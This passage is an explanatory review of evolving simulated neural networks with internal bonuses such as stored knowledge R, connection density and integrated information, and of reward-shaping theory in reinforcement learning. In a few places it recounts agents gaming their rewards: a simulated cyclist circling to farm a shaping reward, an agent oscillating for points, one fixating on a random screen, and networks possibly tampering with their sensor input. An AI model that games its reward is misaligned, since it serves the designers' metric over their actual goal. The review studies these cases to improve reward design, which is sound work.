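4. Otherwise, store the copy and delete every candidate that it dominates or equals on all objectives. Return to step 2.

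Under these rules, a mutant with higher R and the same task performance always replaces its parent. But the network with the highest R also stays, even if it gets every block wrong, so the program spends part of its time mutating it. Schossau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a measure that conflicts with the task under their multiplied bonus might still be useful in this kind of selection, because good performers would survive alongside networks that score high on the measure.

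### Aiming for a value, or only sorting by it

Some measures are not better the higher they are. Smearedness is an example, since information in one node is fragile and information copied into every node wastes memory. For such a measure, the program can reward closeness to a target S*. One simple formula is

W = 1.1^(C − I) × (1 + max(0, 1 − |S − S*|/S*)).

If S* is 4, a network with a smearedness of 4 gets the full factor of 2, a network with 2 gets a factor of 1.5, and a network with 8 or more gets no bonus. Beyond the target, extra copies of the same information no longer increase the bonus. But useless copies can still bring a network up to the target, and the researcher has to know where to set the target. Kirkpatrick tried targets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and looked for the best target with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best performer of each type.

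MAP-Elites takes the internal measures out of the comparison between networks altogether:

1. Create random networks and calculate each one's task performance, R and smearedness.
2. Place each network in the cell of a grid that matches its R and smearedness. Kirkpatrick's illustration has three ranges of R, from 0 to 3 bits, and six ranges of smearedness, from 0 to 12, which make 18 cells.
3. If two networks fall into the same cell, keep only the one with the better task performance.
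4. Pick a stored network at random, mutate a copy, and return to step 2 with the copy.

A network competes only with networks of similar R and smearedness, and a high R never lets it displace a better performer. A weak performer with an R of 2.5 bits therefore survives until a better one appears in its cell. A mutation that does not yet affect behaviour may place the network in an empty cell if it raises R across a cell boundary, for example from 0.9 to 1.1 bits. If it raises R from 0.2 to 0.9 bits, the network stays in its old cell, where the higher R gives it no advantage.

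### A reward that cannot change the best behaviour

Extra rewards have long caused trouble in reinforcement learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

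Klassen also gives a version small enough to calculate. An agent moves along four places in a row, with the goal after the last. It loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To guide the agent, a designer adds 3 points for every step forward between the four places. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. An agent that does this for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

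Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward without this problem. The designer gives every state s of the task a number ψ(s), its potential. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives

F(s,s′) = γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

on top of the normal reward r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the row of four places, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well, and let γ be 1. A step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now costs 3 extra points. A round trip costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

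The theorem states that such a reward never changes which policies are optimal, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state. To prove it, let Q(s,a) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

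where E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Now subtract ψ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γψ(s′) and subtract it again:

Q(s,a) − ψ(s) = E[r + γψ(s′) − ψ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − ψ(s′))].

The terms r + γψ(s′) − ψ(s) are the normal reward plus the extra reward F. If Q̂(s,a) stands for Q(s,a) − ψ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s,a) = E[r + F + γ max Q̂(s′,a′)].

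This is the equation from the start, but for the task with the extra reward. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values in the new task. These differ from the old values by ψ(s), which is the same for every action in state s. The same action therefore has the highest value in both tasks, which proves the theorem. Klassen adds that the values of any other policy also shift by ψ(s), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

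Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve a task's optimal policies.

### Why evolution gains nothing from such a reward

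Over a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), almost all of the extra reward cancels. Let ψ₀, ψ₁, …, ψ_N be the potentials of the states that an agent passes through in N steps. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γψ₁ − ψ₀) + γ(γψ₂ − ψ₁) + … + γ^(N−1)(γψ_N − ψ_(N−1)) = γ^N ψ_N − ψ₀.

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. In the row of four places, an agent that reaches the goal from the first place collects 9 − 0 = 9 extra points, however often it turns back on the way.

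An agent can influence where its episode ends, so it can gain from a high final potential. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), Grześ proposed a remedy in 2017 that sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The sum is then −ψ₀, which depends only on where the agent started.

The following point about evolution is an inference from this sum, not a result that Ng, Forbes or their colleagues report. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm scores each agent by its total reward G over the episode, and all agents start from the same state or set of states, as in the block game. A potential-based reward with a fixed end potential then changes every agent's score to G + c, where c is the same for all agents. The ranking stays the same, so tournament selection picks the same parents as before.

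Adding the constant doesn't help in the lottery either. If fitness is 1.1^G, adding c to G multiplies every agent's fitness by 1.1^c, so the chances don't change. If fitness is G itself, a positive constant only weakens selection. For the earlier networks with fitness 7 and 3, adding 10 points to each would change the chances from 70% and 30% to 57% and 43%.

Reinforcement learning can benefit from the same reward because the learner adjusts its behaviour after every step, before the terms cancel. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates of Q already include the potential. The reward therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates. An evolutionary algorithm that receives only a total at the end of each life has no step-by-step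 estimates to improve in this way.

When evolution ranks agents by their totals, a bonus can therefore help only if it changes how at least some agents rank, including which agents tie. A bonus that does this can also change which agent wins. For example, suppose a perfect block-catcher has an R of 1 bit, and a rival has 62 correct decisions and an R of 3 bits. The perfect network's two extra correct decisions multiply its fitness by 1.46, but the rival's bracket is 1.5 times as large (2 instead of 4/3), so the rival gets about 2% more copies.

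This does not happen with every bonus. If the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × R/R_max, it can multiply fitness by at most 1.2, which is less than the factor of 1.21 gained by correcting one decision. The bonus can therefore decide between networks with the same task performance, but it can never rank a worse performer above a better one. It still protects mutations that don't affect behaviour yet. A gate that adds 1 bit of R in a population that has none would have about a 12% chance of spreading, instead of 1%. However, the bonus can't make up for the loss of even one correct decision, so it helps a population move across flat regions of the fitness landscape but does little to help it cross valleys.

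### Rewards for curiosity

The 1999 theorem covers extra rewards that depend only on the current and next state. Many rewards in reinforcement learning depend on more than that. Intrinsic motivation, for example, refers to automatic rewards that encourage behaviour such as exploration. An agent may be rewarded for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly. Such rewards depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Like internal bonuses, they apply to many tasks but can also distract the agent. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent rewarded for unpredictability became "addicted" to a screen showing random images.

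In their 2024 paper, they convert such rewards into a potential-based form. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step, when the program subtracts all of them again, adjusted for discounting. If Fₙ is the intrinsic reward at step n, the final one is

F′_(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) Fₙ, summed over all earlier steps n.

They prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if no intrinsic reward depends on the agent's later actions. In two small test worlds, the method kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up learning. The intrinsic rewards are deliberately deducted late to make it hard for the agent to learn that they never affect its total, so they can still guide it in the meantime.

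This deduction makes every agent's total intrinsic reward exactly zero, so an evolutionary algorithm that selects on total reward would get no bonus.

The late deduction also fails in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, and agents with the deduction never scored a point. The deduction failed because it has to be adjusted for discounting. With a γ of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the program has to deduct about 23,000 points at the end to cancel a single point from the first step. Agents did better when the program took back each reward one step after giving it, but they still did significantly worse than agents that kept the intrinsic reward.

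They also tried reducing the intrinsic reward gradually to zero by the middle of training, after which only the game's own points counted. These agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the reward approached zero and never recovered. The evolutionary counterpart would be an internal bonus that shrinks over the generations. Fitness would then depend only on task performance by the end, but the result in Montezuma's Revenge is a reason to test whether abilities persist after the bonus is removed.

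The method that worked uses the agent's own estimates of future points and future intrinsic reward, and doesn't make the intrinsic total the same for all behaviour. If an action is worse than the current policy in points, the program lowers its intrinsic reward just enough to keep the action from looking better overall. If an action is at least as good in points, the program raises its intrinsic reward where necessary to keep it from looking worse. It leaves all other intrinsic rewards unchanged. A version that phased this correction in during training scored significantly higher than the plain intrinsic reward (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

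Forbes and colleagues conclude that an intrinsic reward can change the total reward policies receive and still leave the best policies best, as long as every suboptimal policy stays suboptimal. The small bonus with a limit of 1.2 can meet this condition in the block game because the smallest possible difference in task performance is known to be one decision in 64. In a task with a continuous score, such as distance walked, the difference between two networks can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed bonus is small enough to be safe.

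### When a second objective helps

None of this shows when a bonus makes the search faster, but Brockhoff and colleagues answered that question exactly for an artificial problem with a flat region. They proved that an extra objective can make the same problem either much easier or practically impossible to solve.

The candidates are strings of n bits. A string that consists of a block of ones followed by zeros scores n + 1. The string of all ones scores n + 2, the maximum. Any other string scores the number of zeros in it. For n = 4, 0101 scores 2, 0000 scores 4, 1000, 1100 and 1110 each score 5, and 1111 scores 6. The score first draws the search towards strings with many zeros. Changing the first bit of 0000 gives 1000, the start of a flat path to the best string. Every step along the path is neutral, like a mutation that creates a memory gate before the motors use it.

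A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, flips each digit with probability 1/n, and accepts the new string if it scores at least as high. On the flat path, it moves forwards and backwards at random. Covering a distance of about n therefore takes about n² accepted steps, and each of those takes about n attempts, so the expected time grows as n³.

When the Pareto algorithm described above uses the number of ones as a second objective, the strings on the path no longer tie, because 1100 beats 1000 and 1110 beats 1100. The expected time then grows no faster than n² log n. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, this is about 46,000 attempts instead of 1,000,000.

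If the second objective is the number of zeros, the order along the path reverses. The algorithm ranks 1000 above 1100 and moves away from the best string. It can then reach that string only by flipping at least a third of the digits from zero to one at once. With n = 100, the chance of this in one attempt is roughly 1 in 10⁶⁶. The time needed to find the best string grows exponentially with n, even though the original objective is still included and that string still counts as optimal.

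The number of zeros agrees with the task score for almost all strings, which makes it look like a sensible objective. It fails only on the path, where the search needs guidance. A measure that correlates with task performance among ordinary networks could mislead evolution in the same way if it rewards moving away from the next improvement while the task score is flat.

An objective can help even if it is hard to optimize alone. Brockhoff and colleagues also combined the flat problem with its mirror image, in which zeros and ones swap roles. Each problem takes n³ time alone, but the Pareto algorithm solves both together in at most n² log n. The number of ones in a string guides the search along one path, and the number of zeros along the other. Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues later observed the same effects of extra objectives in experiments on problems that already had more than one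 objective.

The analysis also makes precise Schossau and colleagues' argument that a good measure should not predict task performance too well. An extra objective can affect Pareto selection only if it changes which candidates dominate which. If it ranks all candidates as the task score does, ties included, it has no effect. To help, it has to break a tie in the right direction or protect a candidate that selection on the task score alone would wrongly reject.

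### Rewarding something other than the goal

In reinforcement learning, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked in 2010 which reward a designer should give an agent. The obvious choice is a reward that matches the designer's goal. They treat the choice as a search problem instead. Let f(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole life h, and let the agent learn from some reward function r. The optimal reward function is

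r* = the r that maximises E[f(h)],

where E is the average over the environments in which the agent may find itself. The search includes the reward that matches the goal directly, so the best reward function can never do worse on average than that one. It does better whenever some other reward makes the agent learn faster.

They tested this with an agent in a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box always contained food. The agent had to open a box and eat in the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 10% per step. The designer's score was the amount of food the agent ate in its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box.

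The best reward function rewarded opening a box as well as eating. In a life of 10,000 steps, it gave a well-fed agent 0.3 or 0.7 points, depending on the boxes, and a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 points when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents whose reward depended only on eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Waiting was less efficient because a box took ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other box was usually shorter.

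In another version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food for the first half. No agent could score then, but the best reward function still favoured opening boxes. The agent therefore learned to reach and open them, and it could start eating as soon as the food appeared. An internal bonus is similarly meant to encourage a memory gate before the gate can improve the score.

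These rewards help because the agent has only 10,000 or 20,000 steps and starts without knowing where the boxes are. With unlimited time, its learning method would find the best behaviour for any reward, so an agent rewarded only for food would need little help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that a well-designed internal reward can help a limited agent serve the designer's goals better. An evolving population is also limited, because it is small and loses most neutral mutations by chance.

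Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often than the best function did, but these agents did not take the time to eat. A researcher who judged the reward functions by the number of open boxes would have chosen one of these. Singh and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the extra reward only to guide learning and comparing the reward functions only by how much food the agents ate.

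An internal bonus in evolution usually lacks this outer check, because the bonus is part of the fitness that selection acts on and the researcher fixes its weight in advance. A researcher could add the check by evolving populations with several weights, including zero, and choosing the weight whose final networks perform best on the task when scored without the bonus. Apart from chance errors due to the limited number of runs, the best weight could not do worse on average than no bonus on the tasks used to choose it. But testing ten weights with 128 populations each, the number that Schossau and colleagues ran for each measure, would take 1,280 evolutionary runs. Unless the chosen weight also works on other tasks, this would take more computation than the bonus is likely to save, and it would bring back the problem-by-problem tuning that internal measures were supposed to avoid.

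## Eight internal measures tested on two tasks

Schossau and colleagues gave eight measures the same multiplicative bonus, one at a time and without tuning it to each measure, and compared the results with evolution on the task score alone. The measures were genome length, graph diameter, connection density, sparseness, R, the approximate integrated information Φ_atomic, and the two forms of predictive information. The paper appeared on 25 December 2015 in the *Entropy* special issue *Information Theoretic Incentives for Cognitive Systems*, but belongs to the journal's 2016 volume, so citations give either year.

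A preprint from November 2015 is inconsistent about wiring density. Schossau's dissertation, *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems* (2017), reports different results for the same experiment. The later results are better supported, and they overturn the preprint's most striking finding, that sparse wiring helps in one task and dense wiring in the other.

### The design

For each of the eight measures, 128 populations of 100 Markov Brains evolved for 10,000 generations, and another 128 evolved without a bonus. The block game alone used 1,152 populations. Genomes mutated at the same rate as in the earlier block-game experiments, but duplications and deletions each had a 5% chance of occurring. All gates were deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs.

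Schossau and colleagues traced the line of descent in every population and averaged task performance over the 128 lines. They compared the networks at the end using each line's ancestor from three generations before the last, because the final generation contains harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed.

The first task was the block game in a 20 by 20 world, scored by the number of correct decisions in 80 games. In the second, a network had to produce a random-looking sequence of zeros and ones, and its only input was a bit that switched between 0 and 1 at every step. After 500 steps, the program compressed the output with the Lempel-Ziv-Welch algorithm, which replaces repeated stretches with single symbols, and counted the symbols. Regular sequences compress to fewer symbols. A string of 500 zeros compresses to 32, because the algorithm splits it into pieces of one, two, three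 and so on up to 31 zeros, plus a final piece of four. A strict alternation of 0 and 1 compresses to 44. Schossau and colleagues plot averages between about 95 and 120 for evolved networks.

Psychologists use a similar task to test people for dementia, since producing an unpredictable sequence draws on memory. Deterministic networks need memory for it too. A network with three memory nodes has eight memory states and two possible inputs, which give 16 combinations of the two, so it starts repeating itself after at most 16 steps. To run for 500 steps without repeating a combination, a network needs at least eight memory nodes, which allow 2 × 2⁸ = 512 combinations. A network with random gates would solve the task trivially, so the gates had to be deterministic.

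Schossau and colleagues tested only the other seven measures on the second task, random numbers. The environment there contains only the alternating bit, which the sensor always shows, so no uncertainty remains for the memory to reduce. R would be zero for every network, and a bonus for it would change nothing. They could have avoided this by defining the step number as part of the environment. The sensor would then have revealed only whether the step was odd or even, and a network with a different memory state at each step would have had an R of log₂ 250, or about 8 bits.

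### Two accounts of the same experiment

Schossau and colleagues report in the preprint's results section that five of the eight bonuses improved block catching. With these bonuses, populations adapted faster and reached a higher average score. The dissertation's account matches the preprint's only in part.

| Measure rewarded | Block catching, preprint of 2015 | Block catching, dissertation of 2017 |
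|---|---|---|
| Genome length | Better, one of the two best | No significant difference reported |
| Sparseness | Better, one of the two best | Worse (p < 0.05) |
| Connection density | Worse | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Graph diameter | Better | Better (p < 0.05) |
| Φ_atomic | Better | Better (p < 0.05) |
| R | Better | No significant difference reported |
| Predictive information, sensor to sensor | No improvement | Worse (p < 0.01) |
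| Predictive information, sensor to motor | No improvement | No significant difference reported |

The preprint's results seemed puzzling because longer genomes make room for more connections, while rewarding sparseness favours having few. Schossau and colleagues suggested that a network needs new connections but also needs to lose the useless ones quickly. In the random-number task, rewarding genome length, diameter or Φ_atomic helped again, but this time rewarding density improved performance and rewarding sparseness lowered it. They inferred that this task requires a network to keep its new connections.

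The preprint's conclusions do not fit this account. Schossau and colleagues list density among the measures that generally improve performance in both tasks, along with Φ_atomic, diameter and, where it applies, R. They add that sparseness helps less than density and that nobody should use it without evidence that it suits the problem. They don't mention genome length, even though it is supposedly the best accelerator.

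In the dissertation, Schossau reports that three measures helped instead of five: density, diameter and Φ_atomic. The same three helped with random numbers (p < 0.01). He calls the results of the two tasks very similar, and no effect reverses from one task to the other. He argues that rewarding sparseness did harm because Markov Brains start small and have to grow to match the problem, and a reward for few connections works against this growth from the beginning.

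### Why the later account is more credible

In the dissertation, Schossau tested the average scores with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the networks from two conditions together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The preprint's results section has no statistical test of these scores, but its conclusions agree with the dissertation's on density.

The data probably did not change between the preprint and the dissertation, since their charts have the same axes, the same conditions and nearly the same captions. Someone probably misread the chart of average scores and swapped the curves for density and sparseness in the block-catching half. That would explain the reversal, but not the demotion of genome length and R. This is an inference, as Schossau does not explain the change. His chapter still contains traces of the older reading, including the claim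 that the effects of density and sparseness depend on the task.

The correction may date from the journal version, which Schossau and colleagues published in *Entropy*. Its reference list ends with a 2001 paper by Knowles, Watson and Corne on turning one objective into several. The dissertation cites that paper in its revised discussion, but the corresponding passage of the preprint does not.

The evidence supports a bonus for density in both tasks, but it doesn't support the reversal. The evidence is weaker for the other two helpful measures, diameter and Φ_atomic. If none of the eight bonuses had any effect, about a third of such experiments would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Density easily meets a stricter threshold. The other two don't clearly meet it in the block game, but they also helped in the random-number task, which used separate populations.

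The comparison between density and sparseness is slightly uneven because the two bonuses reward the same change in wiring differently. Raising density from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies fitness by 1.3/1.1, or 1.18. The reverse change raises sparseness from 0.7 to 0.9 and multiplies fitness by 1.9/1.7, or 1.12. Rewarding density may therefore have helped partly because its bonus was stronger. Bonus strength can't explain the harm from rewarding sparseness, since a weaker bonus should have a smaller effect, whether good or bad.

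It is also unclear what density contributes. Schossau and colleagues single it out as the measure that raised nearly all the others when they rewarded it together with block catching. A network with more connections has more ways to store and combine readings, so the bonus may supply raw material from which selection on the task score builds a memory. According to the preprint's results section, genome length was the best bonus. If that were right, it would strongly support this explanation, because a longer genome need not encode anything more. The dissertation's results suggest that the benefit comes from actual connections rather than from space for them in the genome.

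### How many populations became perfect

An average can rise because mediocre networks get slightly better, so Schossau and colleagues also counted the populations that solved the block game completely. They give these counts only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 35, so even under the best bonus, at most about 27% of the 128 populations produced a perfect network. The preprint's chart marks one of its nine bars as significantly different. Schossau reports that density was significantly the most reliable bonus for producing perfect networks.

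Counts like these can reveal only large effects. In earlier work, about 10% of populations solved the game, which would be 13 of 128. A bonus would have to raise that number to at least 25 for a standard chi-squared test comparing the two proportions to give a p-value below 0.05. An increase from 13 to 20 would save a researcher a lot of computing but would not be statistically significant. A harmful effect would be significant only if the number fell to four or fewer.

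This matters particularly for R. Schossau reports no significant benefit from R, but that doesn't show the bonus is useless. Kirkpatrick later found a highly significant benefit using 800 populations per condition.

It also limits what one can say about predictive information. The preprint and the dissertation both conclude that rewarding either form, sensor-to-sensor or sensor-to-motor, reduced the number of optimal performers in both tasks. But the chart they refer to covers only block catching, and Schossau and colleagues don't define a perfect score for the random-number task. Of the two forms, only sensor-to-sensor significantly lowered average block-catching performance. Schossau nevertheless warns against the sensor-to-motor form, citing statistical significance and the chart of perfect networks. The results give no reason to reward either form in these tasks, but they don't establish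 harm in all four combinations of form and task.

Rewarding the sensor-to-motor form can be expected to do harm when the output should look random. A network that copies its alternating input has the maximum 1 bit of sensor-to-motor information, but its output compresses to only 44 symbols. Fitness grows by a factor of 1.1 per symbol, so a bonus that at most doubles fitness is worth only about seven symbols, too few to make up for so low a score. Among networks with similar scores, however, the bonus favours those with more predictable output. Schossau and colleagues found that sensor-to-motor information rose in this task when they rewarded it along with performance.

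If the sensor simply alternates, each reading determines the next, so every network should have exactly 1 bit of sensor-to-sensor information, and a bonus for it should multiply every fitness by the same factor. Yet in other runs of the same task, Schossau and colleagues found that sensor-to-sensor information rose when they selected for sensor-to-motor information. The networks must have been able to alter the recorded sensor states, perhaps because gates can write into sensor nodes. A bonus for sensor-to-sensor information would then reward networks for interfering with their input.

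Schossau and colleagues suspect that the one-step delay is part of the problem, since both tasks need memory. They suggest using a longer delay, or counting only what the sensors add to the network's previous action.

### Selecting on the measure alone

A bonus might help simply because raising the measure automatically raises the task score. Schossau and colleagues give the example of an agent selected for knowledge about the world, which might have to move in ways that also happen to catch blocks. To check, they repeated the experiment with the task score removed from fitness, so that selection acted on only one internal measure.

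Each measure rose when networks were selected for it. In the random-number task, this selection did not substantially change performance, though selecting for Φ_atomic had a measurable but very small effect. Schossau and colleagues think a network cannot have a Φ_atomic above zero unless information flows through it. With no task to control that flow, it is effectively random, and this task rewards random output.

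The result makes it unlikely that density, for instance, is just a proxy for the random-number score. Selecting for density alone produced dense networks that performed poorly on the task. Rewarding both density and the task score led to better performance than rewarding the task score alone. The benefit must come from the combination, in which the density bonus changes the pool of networks from which the task score selects.

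The same runs show, on a small scale, the risk of rewarding an internal measure, because evolution could raise each measure without building the ability it was supposed to indicate. Nothing in the measures prevents this, so only the task score can keep a bonus useful. The weight of the bonus therefore matters, and Schossau and colleagues tested only one weight.

In the text, they state their conclusion about performance only for random numbers, although they also ran the measure-only selection on the block game and plot the results. Their own example was about R, which exists only in the block game, but they do not say whether selection for R alone produced any agents that could catch blocks.

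The control also does not show whether the bonus works by preserving neutral mutations, as Schossau and colleagues propose. The combined runs and the measure-only runs are consistent with this, but equally consistent with the simpler idea that a bonus for density makes networks larger and so gives later mutations more gates to change. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need a record of individual mutations along the lines of descent that shows which ones spread while they had no effect on the task and whether later improvements depended on them.

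Selecting for one measure often changed others. Selecting for measures that benefit from more connections lengthened the genome, and selecting for sparseness shortened it. Selecting for either Φ_atomic or R raised the other to some extent, and Schossau and colleagues conjecture that a network has to integrate information to form a model of its surroundings, even one it never uses. Selecting for sensor-to-motor information raised the sensor-to-sensor form in both tasks, but selecting for the sensor-to-sensor form raised sensor-to-motor information only in the block game. Schossau and colleagues don't explain this difference. These side effects make it difficult to attribute a benefit to the specific property being rewarded.

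A bonus also takes computing time. With 100 networks and 10,000 generations, the program calculates the measure a million times per population and 128 million times per condition. Schossau and colleagues therefore recommend density and diameter, which are quick to compute. They prefer diameter to density, and Schossau kept that preference in the dissertation even though density had the more significant effect there.

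### Must a useful measure be a poor predictor?

Schossau and colleagues say it is crucial that a measure not allow predictions about performance. They say R meets this requirement because an agent can have knowledge without using it, or perform well using only its sensors. In the same passage, they write that R and performance are usually correlated.

The two statements conflict if taken literally, since a correlated measure does allow imperfect predictions. The examples show only that R doesn't predict the task score perfectly. That is true of every measure in the experiment, so it can't be used to choose among them.

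The results don't favour the strict version either. Edlund and colleagues had already found in their maze experiment that integrated information increases with fitness, which makes it a poor candidate for a bonus under the strict rule. Yet Φ_atomic helped in both of Schossau and colleagues' tasks. The maze was a different task, so this is only a rough check, but it counts against the rule. A measure can also satisfy the rule and still be useless. For example, how often the number 7 occurs in a genome doesn't predict performance, and rewarding it would only draw selection away from performance.

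A useful bonus adds information that the current task score lacks. Suppose half of the networks that get 64 of 80 blocks right also store the block's direction in a node that the motors do not yet use. R distinguishes these networks from the other half, which have the same task score. R may still correlate strongly with the task score across all networks, from the worst to the perfect, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to whether the bonus will help.

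Among populations with the same task score at generation 1,000, if those with higher R, density or Φ_atomic tend to have better networks at generation 10,000, the measure helps predict later performance. Testing this would require no new evolution, because the 128 populations that evolved without a bonus already supply both the early measures and the final scores.

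## Why rewarding stored knowledge speeds up evolution

In the later account of the eight-measure experiment, which compared 128 populations per condition, a bonus for R had no clearly significant effect. Kirkpatrick ran a larger test, with 800 populations of block-catchers that received the bonus and 800 that did not, each for 40,000 generations. The bonus clearly improved average task performance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷). He calls the method R-augmentation, and his dissertation collects several papers on it that he wrote with Hintze between 2019 and 2021.

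The p-value is so small largely because there were many runs, and the gain in final performance can be modest. In another experiment, with 100 populations per condition and 20,000 generations, networks without the bonus ended at about 97.4% correct decisions in both the block game and the number-comparison task. The bonus added about 1 percentage point in the block game and half a point in the other task. However, populations with the bonus reached the level of the others much earlier, so the main effect to explain is the gain in speed.

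### How an unused memory survives

Kirkpatrick adopted Schossau and colleagues' 2015 explanation that the bonus preserves a gate that stores a useful fact until a later mutation connects the gate to the motors. After that, selection for task performance alone can sustain the memory.

The bonus makes a new gate less likely to be lost during the wait. If the gate appears in one of 100 networks that perform equally well and adds 1 bit of R, the bonus multiplies that network's fitness by 4/3. Without the bonus, the probability that the random draw for the next generation never picks this network is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With the bonus, it is 26%. The difference grows over the following generations. The table also assumes that one in 1,000 copies of the gate gains the connection to the motors.

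| Fate of the new gate | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Still present after one generation | 63% | 74% |
| Still present after ten generations | 16% | 46% |
| Some copy eventually gains the connection | about 5% | 46% |
| The same, if mutations break the gate in one copy out of ten | about 1% | 32% |

The last row is the most realistic, because these genomes mutate a lot. At a rate of 0.5% per number, a genome of 5,000 numbers changes in about 25 places every time the program copies it. If 20 of the numbers determine what the gate does, mutations break the gate in about a tenth of the copies. Without a bonus, nothing selects against the broken copies, so even if a gate has spread through the whole population by luck, about half of its copies no longer work after seven generations. With the bonus, a network that loses the gate loses a quarter of its fitness.

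The bonus can favour a mutation that does some harm. If a new gate adds 1 bit of R but results in one fewer correct decision, fitness still rises by about 10% (4/3 divided by 1.21). Kirkpatrick therefore suggests that the bonus may also smooth the fitness landscape, letting a population cross a valley that would otherwise stop it.

Both effects help only if the agent is close to being able to use the stored fact. If the motors need four more mutations before they can use the block's direction, the bonus preserves a memory that may never improve the agent's behaviour.

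### Looking for the mechanism in evolved networks

To find out where the improvement comes from, Kirkpatrick compared 500 populations with the bonus and 500 without it after 10,000 generations. These Markov Brains could use five kinds of gate: deterministic logic, random logic, small neural networks, arithmetic functions, and a mixture of the last two. If the bonus worked by favouring better components, the proportions of each kind should have changed. They stayed about the same, but networks that evolved with the bonus had about half a gate more on average.

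Kirkpatrick thinks the extra half gate may reflect gates that raise R without yet improving performance. That fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because storing information takes gates, so a bonus for R would probably leave more of them in the network whether or not they later became useful.

He also counted feedback loops, since a Markov Brain can't remember anything without them. He looked for gates that write back into a node they read, and for pairs of nodes that feed each other. Each kind stayed at around 8% of all connections, with and without the bonus. The count leaves out longer loops, and it doesn't separate loops that store the block's direction from loops that store nothing useful.

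Finally, Kirkpatrick followed the lines of descent and recorded how much each mutation changed R and task performance. Most mutations changed neither. Among the rest, mutations that changed both by large amounts were more common with the bonus, while those in the control runs mostly changed performance alone. The distributions differed significantly in both the size of the changes (p < 0.0001) and their number (p < 10⁻⁷). He concludes that the bonus works by changing the course of evolution, not by producing a different kind of network.

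This conclusion is reasonable, but the mutations don't show that the bonus preserves unused memory. If the bonus preserves neutral mutations, the line of descent should contain mutations that raise R and leave performance unchanged, followed by others that raise performance by using the stored information. Selection for the task would favour a mutation that improves both at once even without the bonus. R and performance can also change together simply because the program measures R while the agent plays, so a mutation that makes the agent move differently also changes what its sensors detect and what its memory can add.

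Kirkpatrick acknowledges he could not confirm that the bonus saved useful memory mutations that would otherwise have been lost by chance. The explanation remains plausible, and the calculation above shows the effect could be large, but nobody has observed it directly.

His data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could identify the mutations that raised R while performance stayed the same, undo them one at a time in the final network, and measure how much performance falls. If the explanation is right, undoing these mutations should lower performance more than undoing neutral mutations from runs without the bonus.

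Another good control would be to reward useless knowledge. Kirkpatrick suggests giving the blocks colours that don't matter for the task and rewarding networks for remembering those colours, but he did not run this experiment. If this bonus helped as much as the usual one, the benefit would come from having more gates rather than from what they store.

### Which networks benefit

If the bonus works by rescuing memory, it should help most in networks that have trouble evolving memory. In *The Evolution of Representations in Genetic Programming Trees*, Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2019) compared three designs built from arithmetic operations, with 400 populations per condition. One was a Markov Brain with arithmetic gates. The other two used trees, in which each operation combines two values and passes the result towards the root. A "forest" has a separate tree for each hidden node and motor node,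 while a "vector" network has one tree that calculates them all together.

Without a bonus, the forests evolved the most R and the vector networks the least. Adding the bonus raised R in all three designs. It significantly improved the vector networks' performance in the block game, but had little effect on the Markov Brains' task performance and almost none on the forests'. Kirkpatrick and Hintze conclude that the bonus helps only systems that otherwise struggle to form memories.

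The pattern fits the explanation, but it rests on one clear success among three designs. The vector networks also performed worst, so they had the most room to improve for any reason. They were the worst in the number-comparison task too, where Kirkpatrick and Hintze report no significant gain for them.

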